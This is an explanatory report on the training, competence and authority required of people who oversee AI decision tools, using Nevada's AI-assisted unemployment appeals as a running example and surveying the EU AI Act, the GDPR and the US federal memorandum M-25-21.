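# Training and competence requirements for people who oversee AI

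## Who oversees AI and what a law can require of them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches an AI system in use, questions its output and steps in when it is wrong or harmful. Laws and policies in many countries rely on such oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Ben Green's review of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to keep room for human discretion. Because oversight can work only as well as the person doing it, some rules also set requirements for that person, ranging from a vague expectation of training to formal proof of skill.

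### A benefits referee in Nevada

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state official called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and writes a decision within 30 days. In March 2026 the state was about to give much of that work to a tool run by Google. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the hearing record, checks it against Nevada law and issues a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must then review and approve the ruling, which the agency expects to take another 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a case takes from 10 minutes to several hours.

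The state's contract with Google requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine rulings in ten to be correct. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said the tool no longer did either.

To notice a wrong statute, the referee has to know unemployment law and look the provision up. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes checking the relevant sections of law as part of the job. To notice a missing document, the referee has to know what was in the file, which a polished summary will not reveal. Knowing how such software fails also helps, since an invented fact can read as smoothly as a true one. The referee must also be able and willing to change the ruling in the time available.

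*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so an error missed in this review may be hard to undo. It also reports scholars' worry that staff will feel pressure to approve rulings in haste. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent argues that the agency's whole plan for managing risk depends on a person reviewing every ruling. Yet the agency's own account of the project, *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), describes no training or test for the reviewers. It promotes the AI as an "onboarding and reference tool for staff", so new referees may learn part of their job from the system they are supposed to check.

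### Four groups of people

The term "human oversight" covers several different jobs, and a course that prepares someone for one may be of little use for another.

An **overseer** is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system in use and, when necessary, to intervene in its operation or to disregard or reverse its output. A clear example is a remote operator who monitors a fleet of driverless vehicles and steps in when one of them sends an alert.

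A **professional who decides with AI advice** has a different role from an overseer. A judge who reads a risk score before sentencing still has to pass the sentence, and without the judge there would be no decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this professional to a gate, through which every decision must pass, and the overseer to a switch, which can redirect a process that would otherwise run on its own. It defines a human overseer as someone "systematically prepared" to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates, so preparation is part of what makes someone an overseer. A person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is a gate rather than an overseer.

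The Nevada referee is a gate too, because no ruling takes effect without the referee's signature, but the state also relies on the referee to catch the tool's mistakes. Such double roles are common. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also overrides its errors. EU law allows an overseer to be an employee who uses the system for work, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar. But the two roles can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable on paper. More training for the manager would not remove this conflict. Baum and Laux suggest having a second, independent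 person review the pattern of decisions.

The manager who chooses to deploy an AI system may never look at its output, but decides which error rate is acceptable, how many cases each reviewer gets and what happens to slow reviewers. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI output over critical scrutiny. A law that requires training only for front-line staff does not ensure that managers understand this risk.

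Finally, an **auditor or regulator** checks from outside, usually after the fact and with records of many cases, and can find some faults that no one else can see. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A caseworker can judge each claim on its merits but can't tell whether the model selects one group of claimants too often. Detecting that requires totals across claims and enough knowledge of statistics to interpret them.

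### Awareness, literacy, competence, qualification and authority

Rules and guidance use several terms for what people who oversee AI should have, and the differences matter in practice. *Awareness*, the least demanding, means knowing that an AI system is involved and that it can be wrong. *AI literacy* is the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. *Competence* is the ability to do the oversight task to a given standard, which is different from having attended a training session. A *qualification* is formal proof of competence, such as a certificate, an examination pass or a licence. *Authority* is permission to change the outcome.

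A person can have a qualification, competence or authority without having the others. A referee with a law degree and twenty years of hearings may still be poor at spotting what an AI summary has left out, and one who spots every omission lacks authority if they need a supervisor's consent to depart from the draft. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", or the review is a token gesture. Organisations seem prone to take the authority for granted. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as a mistaken assumption.

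Judging an overseer's competence requires a standard, and two measures make up most of it. The **detection rate** is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the **false override rate** is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a fault until they have enough evidence to act. An overseer who acts on less evidence will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

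A made-up example shows why both numbers count. Suppose the Nevada tool issues 1,000 rulings and gets 900 right, as the contract requires. A referee with a detection rate of 60 percent catches 60 of the 100 wrong rulings and lets 40 through. If the same referee has a false override rate of 5 percent, 45 correct rulings also turn into wrong ones. The total after review is 85 errors, a modest improvement on 100. At a false override rate of 8 percent the total would be 112, and the state would have done better with no referee at all. In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

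*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

This assumes that the referee replaces every wrong ruling they catch with a right one, and it counts all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the tool were right 99 percent of the time, the same referee, who catches 60 percent of wrong rulings and overturns 5 percent of right ones, would catch 6 errors and introduce about 50 in every 1,000 rulings.

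The opposite failing is **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A referee who approves everything has a false override rate and a detection rate of zero, but in Nevada would still be right nine times in ten, so the habit is hard to notice, even for the referee. Sterz and colleagues explain that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to attend to something else, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes the project, made a similar point: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

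### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions for achieving it, and call an overseer effective if and only if all four hold.

- **Access to the relevant knowledge** (in their term, "epistemic access"). The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. This need not be perfect knowledge.
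- **Power to change the outcome** ("causal power"). The overseer's action makes a real difference. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's objections.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away. So can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
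- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist official who uses an override to push down applicants of colour may have the knowledge, power and self-control and still fail here.

On this account, knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A referee who has ten minutes and no real chance to find the error is not responsible in that sense, even if they signed the ruling. The conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. A legislator can therefore use the conditions as a list of what to look for, but not as a minimum standard.

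Training, they argue, could in principle improve overseers' knowledge, self-control, power and intentions. It can teach them what to look for, how to notice lapses of attention earlier, how to carry out particular interventions, and what the job is for. It can do most for knowledge, although no course will supply a document that the interface hides. For self-control, it can help people recognise that they are drifting, but it cannot shorten the shift or make the task less monotonous. It can do even less about power, because a course can show someone how to use an override but cannot grant permission to use it. As for intentions, explaining the role may remove honest misunderstandings, but it will not cancel a bonus for speed or protect anyone who annoys a manager. Only the employer can ensure that operators can act independently without fear of repercussions, which Fox Rothschild's *Effective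 Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS report, includes among the conditions for effective oversight.

One working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe similarly held that oversight needs training, design and organisational conditions to be effective, but that these are not themselves oversight. Oversight can therefore fail for some other reason even when a training requirement is fully met.

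### The forms a requirement can take

A law meant to ensure that overseers are competent can take several forms. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each to the Nevada referee as a hypothetical rule.

| Form | What the rule would require | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | The agency should consider training its referees. | Nothing that binds the agency |
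| Duty of effort | The agency must take suitable measures to prepare referees, without guaranteeing the result. | Whether it took measures, and whether they were suitable |
| Duty to assign competent people | The agency may give the review only to referees who are competent to do it. | How the agency decided who was competent |
| Prescribed course | Each referee must complete a course with set content or a set length. | Attendance records and the syllabus |
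| Test | Each referee must reach a set mark before reviewing rulings. | Scores, and the test itself |
| Licence with recurrent checks | A referee may review rulings only while holding a licence, which lapses without fresh training and checks. | Whether the licence is current |

"Stronger" here means that the rule leaves less to the employer's discretion, which does not necessarily make the referee better at the job. A duty to assign competent people, which the EU AI Act imposes for high-risk systems, directly concerns the ability that matters, but unless the law also defines competence, the employer's opinion stands until a regulator or court disagrees. A prescribed course is easier to enforce but in one respect requires less, since a person can sit through it and learn nothing. The usefulness of a test depends almost entirely on its content. An exam on machine learning vocabulary would reveal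 little about a referee's detection rate, whereas a set of old appeals that mixes planted errors with correct rulings would measure both that and the false override rate. Recurrent checks are useful because people forget and suppliers change their software, so a pass from two years ago may concern a system that no longer exists.

In practice, rules often combine these forms, or apply one to overseers and another to everyone else who works with AI. The form can also depend on the level of risk. EDPS (2026), a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is low.

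The scale covers only preparation. Authority, time and workload need separate provisions, because a state could license every referee and still allow them only ten minutes per case. The EDPS checklist covers some of what the scale omits. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it includes questions about trained and competent users and, separately, about operators' authority to override, suspend or disregard the system's output.

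## What European Union law requires

The European Union regulates the training and competence of people who work with AI mainly through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 4 sets a light duty that covers almost everyone who uses AI at work. Articles 14 and 26 set stricter duties for the oversight of high-risk AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, adds a separate test for human involvement in decisions about individuals. In July 2026 the EU's legislators weakened Article 4 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, organisations in the EU must therefore comply with the weakened Article 4 and the GDPR, while the stricter duties will apply in about a year at the earliest.

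The Act divides its duties between two kinds of organisation. A **provider** develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. If Nevada were in the EU, Google would be the provider of the appeals tool and the state agency would be the deployer. An AI system is **high-risk** if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

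### Article 4 before and after July 2026

The original Article 4 applied from 2 February 2025. Providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that people who operated or used AI for them had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The duty covered staff and outsiders such as contractors.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under a new sentence, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that much of the article is unchanged. Organisations must still take into account what their people already know, the setting in which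 they use the AI, and the people they use it on.

Both versions impose a duty of effort, but the old one specified a result to aim for. An inspector could ask what level was sufficient for a given job, whether the staff had reached it and, if not, whether the employer had done its best. The new text gives no basis for these questions, but an inspector can still ask whether the organisation took measures and whether they suited its staff and systems. An employer that does nothing is in breach, but one that offers a relevant course probably is not, even if half the staff fail to understand it.

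The November 2025 proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, would have dropped the duty on organisations entirely and left governments to encourage AI literacy. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the compromise as an "obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model".

Legislators justified the amendment mainly by the burden on smaller firms, but it also gives public bodies more duties. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The European Parliament and Council mention a digital skills framework for citizens and an AI literacy framework for schools as possible models, but neither is aimed at people whose job is to catch a system's errors.

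### What the Commission accepts as compliance

The most detailed official guidance on Article 4 is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025. The Commission wrote it for the article's old wording, but the new duty is lighter, so measures that met the old duty should still be enough.

The answers describe a minimum in four steps. An organisation should make sure its people have a general understanding of AI, including which systems it uses and what their dangers are. It should consider whether it is a provider or a deployer. It should work out what staff need to know about the risks of its particular systems. Then it should choose measures based on these steps, allowing for differences in people's knowledge and in the setting. For example, a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should tell them about hallucination,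 the tendency of such systems to produce false information.

The rest of the guidance is lenient. An organisation does not need a certificate or have to measure what its employees know, and an internal record of its training and other measures is enough. It can normally treat someone with a degree or experience in AI development as AI-literate, although this depends on the tool. The European Commission runs a public collection of companies' literacy programmes, but copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

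The old Article 4 required employers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy but did not require them to check whether anyone had reached it. The amendment closed this gap by removing the requirement to ensure a sufficient level.

In its guidance, the Commission says that asking staff to read the instructions for use "might be ineffective and insufficient" in many cases, even for ordinary systems. For high-risk systems, it says the instructions are not enough, because Article 26 requires staff to have sufficient training to handle the system and ensure human oversight.

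### The stricter rules for high-risk systems

Article 14 is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), they must supply it in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
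- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

This is the nearest thing in EU law to a syllabus for overseers. It fits two of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose: access to the relevant knowledge and power to change the outcome. On self-control, it covers only awareness of automation bias, and it does not address the overseer's intentions. It also describes what the system must make possible, and a provider can build a clear display and a working stop button without meeting the people who will use them. Under Article 9, the provider's measures for managing risk include training for deployers "where appropriate", but the Act does not specify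 when that is.

Under Article 26(2), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training are separate requirements, so a certificate of attendance would not be enough for someone who can't do the job. Read literally, the provision also excludes capable people who have had no training. Because it requires authority and support as well, it addresses some problems that training can't solve.

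Article 26(2) is also worded more strictly than Article 4, without the qualifiers "best extent" and "support the development". If an overseer lacks the necessary competence, the deployer appears to have broken the rule, however hard it tried to comply. The new sentence in Article 4 about not guaranteeing any individual's literacy does not change this, because it limits only the obligation in Article 4. Recital 91, part of the non-binding preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, still states that overseers should have "an adequate level of AI literacy".

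The provision does not define "necessary". The natural reading is that overseers need enough competence to do the five things in Article 14(4) with the particular system they oversee. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures indicated by the provider, so they decide in the first instance what is necessary.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. The provider's oversight measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. No other provision of the Act sets a number of overseers. The two can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply to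 law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because these are among the fields where such systems matter most.

### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 and to safety parts of products a year later. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

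Many systems will remain exempt after the relevant date, because the high-risk rules cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a single unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Private deployers have no such deadline, so a company could in principle use an old system for years without being subject to the duty in Article 26(2). In practice the exemption may be narrower, since suppliers update AI software often and some updates will count as significant changes.

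Other systems fall outside Article 26 because of the product they belong to. For AI safety parts in cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves the requirements to the laws on those products. The amendment moved machinery into the same group. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect the Act's design rules, including Article 14, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. The AI in a factory robot may therefore need a stop function of the kind Article 14 describes, but the AI Act does not oblige the factory to put a competent person in charge of it. General workplace safety law, which has its own training rules, still applies.

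For products that remain under the Act, such as lifts and medical devices, the Commission may limit Article 14, but not Article 26, where product-specific law gives equal or better protection.

### The automation bias clause

The second item in Article 14(4) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Automation bias is also the only bias that the Act mentions in connection with overseers. People can also err in the other direction, through what psychologists call "algorithm aversion", the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

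The clause requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject that reading because Article 14 as a whole demands *effective* oversight. They argue that providers must check whether their measures make overseers aware, and should also take steps to reduce the bias itself.

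Laux and Ruschemeier also think that Article 14's clause on automation bias is aimed at the wrong party, or at least at only one of the right ones. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but research also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, accountability for results and the social environment, most of which the deployer controls. They therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They argue that if the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" competence, training and support must include what it takes to stay aware of it. A deployer would then have to deal with the causes it controls. They call this reading possible and, in their own view, plausible. That seems fair, since Article 26 does not mention the bias and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" give providers room to argue for less.

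A breach would be hard to prove under any interpretation of the law, because awareness is a state of mind. Often there is no agreed right answer against which to judge an overseer's decision. Even a single decision that is clearly wrong rarely shows that the overseer was relying too much on the system, because the same mistake could have other causes. Re-running the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what overseers were told about automation bias, or use time stamps to see whether they approved cases faster than anyone could read them.

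Because the law focuses on automation bias alone, providers that want to avoid complaints about it may have a reason to encourage the opposite error, in which overseers reject the system's output too often. This raises the false override rate, but Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred to err in this direction to keep power with people.

### Which breaches carry a fine

Commentators disagree about whether an organisation can be fined for breaching Article 4, because they are referring to different parts of Article 99.

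Article 99(4) of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of listed duties. These include providers' duties under Article 16, among them the duty to meet the design requirements of Article 14, and deployers' duties under Article 26. Article 99(4) sets no fine for breaching Article 4.

Article 99(1), however, requires every member state to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act by providers, deployers and certain others. The original text mentioned warnings and non-monetary measures as options. The amendment that weakened the literacy duty in Article 4 also added administrative fines, which makes it clearer that a breach of that duty can lead to a fine. National law determines whether it does and how large the fine can be.

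An exception applies at EU level. The amendment gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for certain systems, mainly those whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. For these, the European Parliament and Council allow the AI Office to impose the fines in Article 99(4) for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed". On that wording, a company that sells a chatbot based on its own model could face the €15 million or 3 percent maximum for neglecting its staff's AI literacy. A separate company that only uses the chatbot remains under its national authority.

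| Rule | Who owes the duty | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 | Set by national law; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office is responsible |
| Article 14(4): enable overseers to do five things | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
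| Article 14(5): two people confirm a biometric match | Providers, through measures that deployers carry out | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Article 26(2): assign suitable overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts for small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendment, for somewhat larger ones too. Each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined, which matters for oversight in welfare, policing and migration.

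Fines for poor AI literacy are likely to be rare. The European Commission says penalties must be proportionate and are more likely where there is proof that a lack of training or guidance led to an incident. National authorities were due to start enforcing the article in August 2026, but several states were late in setting them up. The Act does not give injured people a right to compensation, although they may be able to sue under national law.

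### Standards and guidelines still to come

Two kinds of document could make "necessary competence" more specific. One is a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have grouped human oversight with logging and transparency in prEN 18229-1. Work on the Act's standards has run late, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave that delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

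Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standard refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. The standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They think testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best approach, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

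Even a good standard may not settle whether a deployer has picked the right people under Article 26(2), because the presumption of conformity that comes with it covers the design of the system, including Article 14. The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that also cover the section containing Article 26, but these are meant for companies that have to comply with EU product safety law as well.

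The Commission's own guidelines may therefore matter more to deployers. The Act already required guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the amendment extended them to Article 26 but set no date for them. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, deal instead with which systems count as high-risk.

### What the Act expects of regulators and assessment bodies

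The Act is more specific about the expertise of staff at the national authorities that supervise AI. Article 70 requires each member state to give these authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The staff must also know the existing standards and legal requirements. Each state must reassess its staffing and expertise needs every year.

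Article 31 sets requirements for notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. These bodies must have permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's design requirements. A body that uses outside experts must itself be competent enough to judge their work. The amendment adds a list of codes for different types of AI, which applicants must use to specify what they want to assess. The European Parliament and Council say this is meant to ensure that notified bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess.

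These rules don't require individuals to pass an examination or hold a licence, and terms such as "in-depth" are debatable. But the Act names the subjects that regulators must master, requires a yearly review, and ties assessment bodies to particular types of AI. It sets no comparable requirements for overseers, although they are the only people among these groups likely to see an individual wrong decision before it takes effect. Most systems in the listed sensitive uses also don't involve a notified body, so the provider of a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own product.

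### Human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

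The article does not mention competence. The EU's data protection authorities added that test in guidelines they revised in 2018. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Spanish authority's guidance takes its phrase from these guidelines. If the reviewer is not competent, the decision may still be "solely automated" in law, and so possibly unlawful. A person who demands human intervention is also entitled to a proper review by someone able to judge the case.

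Competent oversight may not be enough to keep a decision from counting as automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In that case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still be automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when the provider and deployer have met every oversight duty in the AI Act and the overseer is fully aware of automation bias. The GDPR test depends on what determined the result in the process as a whole.

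An overseer's record of decisions may therefore be better evidence than their training file. If a reviewer has approved 2,000 recommendations in a row, it is hard to argue that the reviewer, rather than the system, made the decisions. But the ruling does not make overrides valuable in themselves. A reviewer who rejects correct outputs at random to look independent would harm the people Article 22 is meant to protect.

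### An employer that ranks job applicants

Suppose a private company in the EU receives 400 applications for a post. It buys a tool that ranks them, and a recruiter invites candidates from the top 20. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a tool typically extracts information from each CV, converts it into numerical form, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist. The recruiter makes the final decision.

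The recruiter's role does not take the tool out of the high-risk category. The Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", according to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) on the law firm blog Data Protection Report. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, by the Irish firm Hayes Solicitors, applies this to hiring and says that a manager's sign-off on the final hire does not lower the risk level of a tool that ranks applications.

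In December 2026 the company has few duties under the AI Act. It must take measures to support the recruiter's AI literacy, and can record them in its own files. A short session on how the tool scores CVs and where it tends to fail would probably be enough.

The GDPR already requires more. The recruiter never opens the other 380 applications, so the ranking alone determined the outcome for those applicants. The GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without any human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. Better training for the recruiter would not solve this. The company would have to change the process, for instance by having the recruiter look at applications from across the ranking with the power to move them up, or rely on one of the article's exceptions and apply its safeguards.

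From 2 December 2027, the company must also comply with Article 26 if the tool is new or has changed significantly. It must assign a competent overseer, tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it puts its own name on the tool, or builds its own AI agent to sift CVs, it becomes a provider and must also meet the requirements of Article 14.

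An example shows what the five abilities in Article 14(4) mean in practice. Suppose the recruitment tool misreads two-column CVs and ranks a well-qualified engineer 312th. A recruiter who understands this limitation will check some of the low-ranked CVs, while one who has learned only that "AI can make mistakes" will probably read the shortlist more carefully and find nothing wrong. The recruiter depends on the provider for such knowledge, and the provider may not have it. Punzi and colleagues explain that many tools are built on another company's general-purpose model, and that missing information about that model can make meaningful oversight difficult for the employer.

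Fairness is even harder to assess. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment tool whose provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool selects three women and four men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. That is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The recruiter has to decide whether the difference is a warning sign or chance. The provider's threshold does not settle the question, because the recruiter has to protect applicants' rights under EU discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context and judges' assessment than on fixed ratios. A competent overseer of such a tool needs some knowledge of statistics and law as well as experience in recruitment.

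If the company asked what exactly its recruiter must learn and how to show it, the Act would leave these points open:

- Content. Article 14(4) describes abilities in general terms. It does not indicate how deep the understanding must go, or whether an overseer of hiring tools needs to know discrimination law.
- Hours. There is no minimum length for training under Article 4 or Article 26, and no requirement for practice on real or simulated cases.
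- Pass mark. The Act sets no detection rate, no limit on false overrides and no test in which to measure them.
- Renewal. An overseer's training never expires, even if the provider replaces the underlying model. The yearly review in Article 70 applies only to the authorities.
- Proof. The Commission accepts an internal record for Article 4, but Article 26 does not specify what would show that a person has the "necessary competence". Attendance lists are the easiest thing for the company to produce. The system's logs may reveal more, if they show how long the recruiter spent on each case and how often the recruiter departed from the ranking.

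A member state could fill some of these gaps for AI that employers use on their workers, because Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers' rights better than the Act does. It is less clear whether that would extend to job applicants.

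## What United States rules require

No general U.S. federal law sets requirements for the people who oversee AI. The most detailed requirement applies to federal agencies and comes from a policy memorandum that the White House can withdraw without Congress. A few states have added rules, and older laws require licenses for some high-risk jobs, such as operating a nuclear reactor. Otherwise, private employers mostly decide who oversees their AI and how to prepare those people.

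### The duty to train federal operators

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that directs how federal agencies are run. Its current policy on AI is a memorandum called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known by its number, M-25-21. OMB director Russell Vought signed it on 3 April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and kept many of the same safeguards.

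The strictest part of the memorandum applies to **high-impact AI**, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on rights or safety. Agencies that use such AI must follow seven minimum practices, one of which is to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The memorandum does not define an operator. On a natural reading, the term covers both overseers and professionals who use AI advice to make decisions, such as an official who reads a fraud score before stopping a payment.

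This goes further than Article 26 of the EU AI Act because it requires recurring training and some assessment. The memorandum is not entirely clear about what the agency must assess. The practice's heading, "Ensure Adequate Human Training and Assessment", suggests the operators themselves, but an agency could argue that reviewing its training programme is enough. The memorandum sets no pass mark and does not bar an operator who does badly from continuing.

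Agencies also choose how often to train. The memorandum uses "must" for the basic duty to train, but only "should" for making the training specific to the AI system and the way the agency uses it. Specific training can teach people which errors to look for. U.S. Medicine describes a tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that listens to medical appointments and drafts notes. Suppose it lists a drug that the patient mentioned having stopped. A doctor who has taken a general course knows that AI makes mistakes, but one trained on this tool would also know to check the medication list against what the patient said before signing, if the trainers knew about the fault.

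Software updates are another weak point. Vought's definition of a "significant modification" includes a change that makes earlier training misleading to users or overseers. Agencies must plan to reassess the system's impact after such a change, but no rule requires them to retrain operators then. An agency that trains operators once a year could therefore comply while they work for months with an outdated understanding of the system.

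A separate practice requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. Unlike Article 26, it doesn't expressly give the operator authority to overrule the system.

The requirements for other people are uneven:

- An agency may give the role of chief AI officer to an existing official only if that person has "significant expertise in AI".
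- The officials who accept the risk of an AI use must be "trained and accountable".
- The person who independently reviews an impact assessment must come from inside the agency and have had no part in developing the system, but needs no particular expertise.
- Federal employees in general have a responsibility to learn the basics of responsible AI use, and agencies "should" offer them training.

A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), concerns the purchase of large language models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to provide staff with a way to report outputs that violate the Unbiased AI Principles. The reporting channel is useful only if the people using the model can recognise such outputs.

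### Which federal systems escape the duty

M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, hiring and decisions on applications for federal benefits. If a federal agency ran the Nevada appeals tool, the presumption would very probably apply, and the referees would be entitled to training. But the memorandum does not cover state agencies, even when they make the same kinds of decision.

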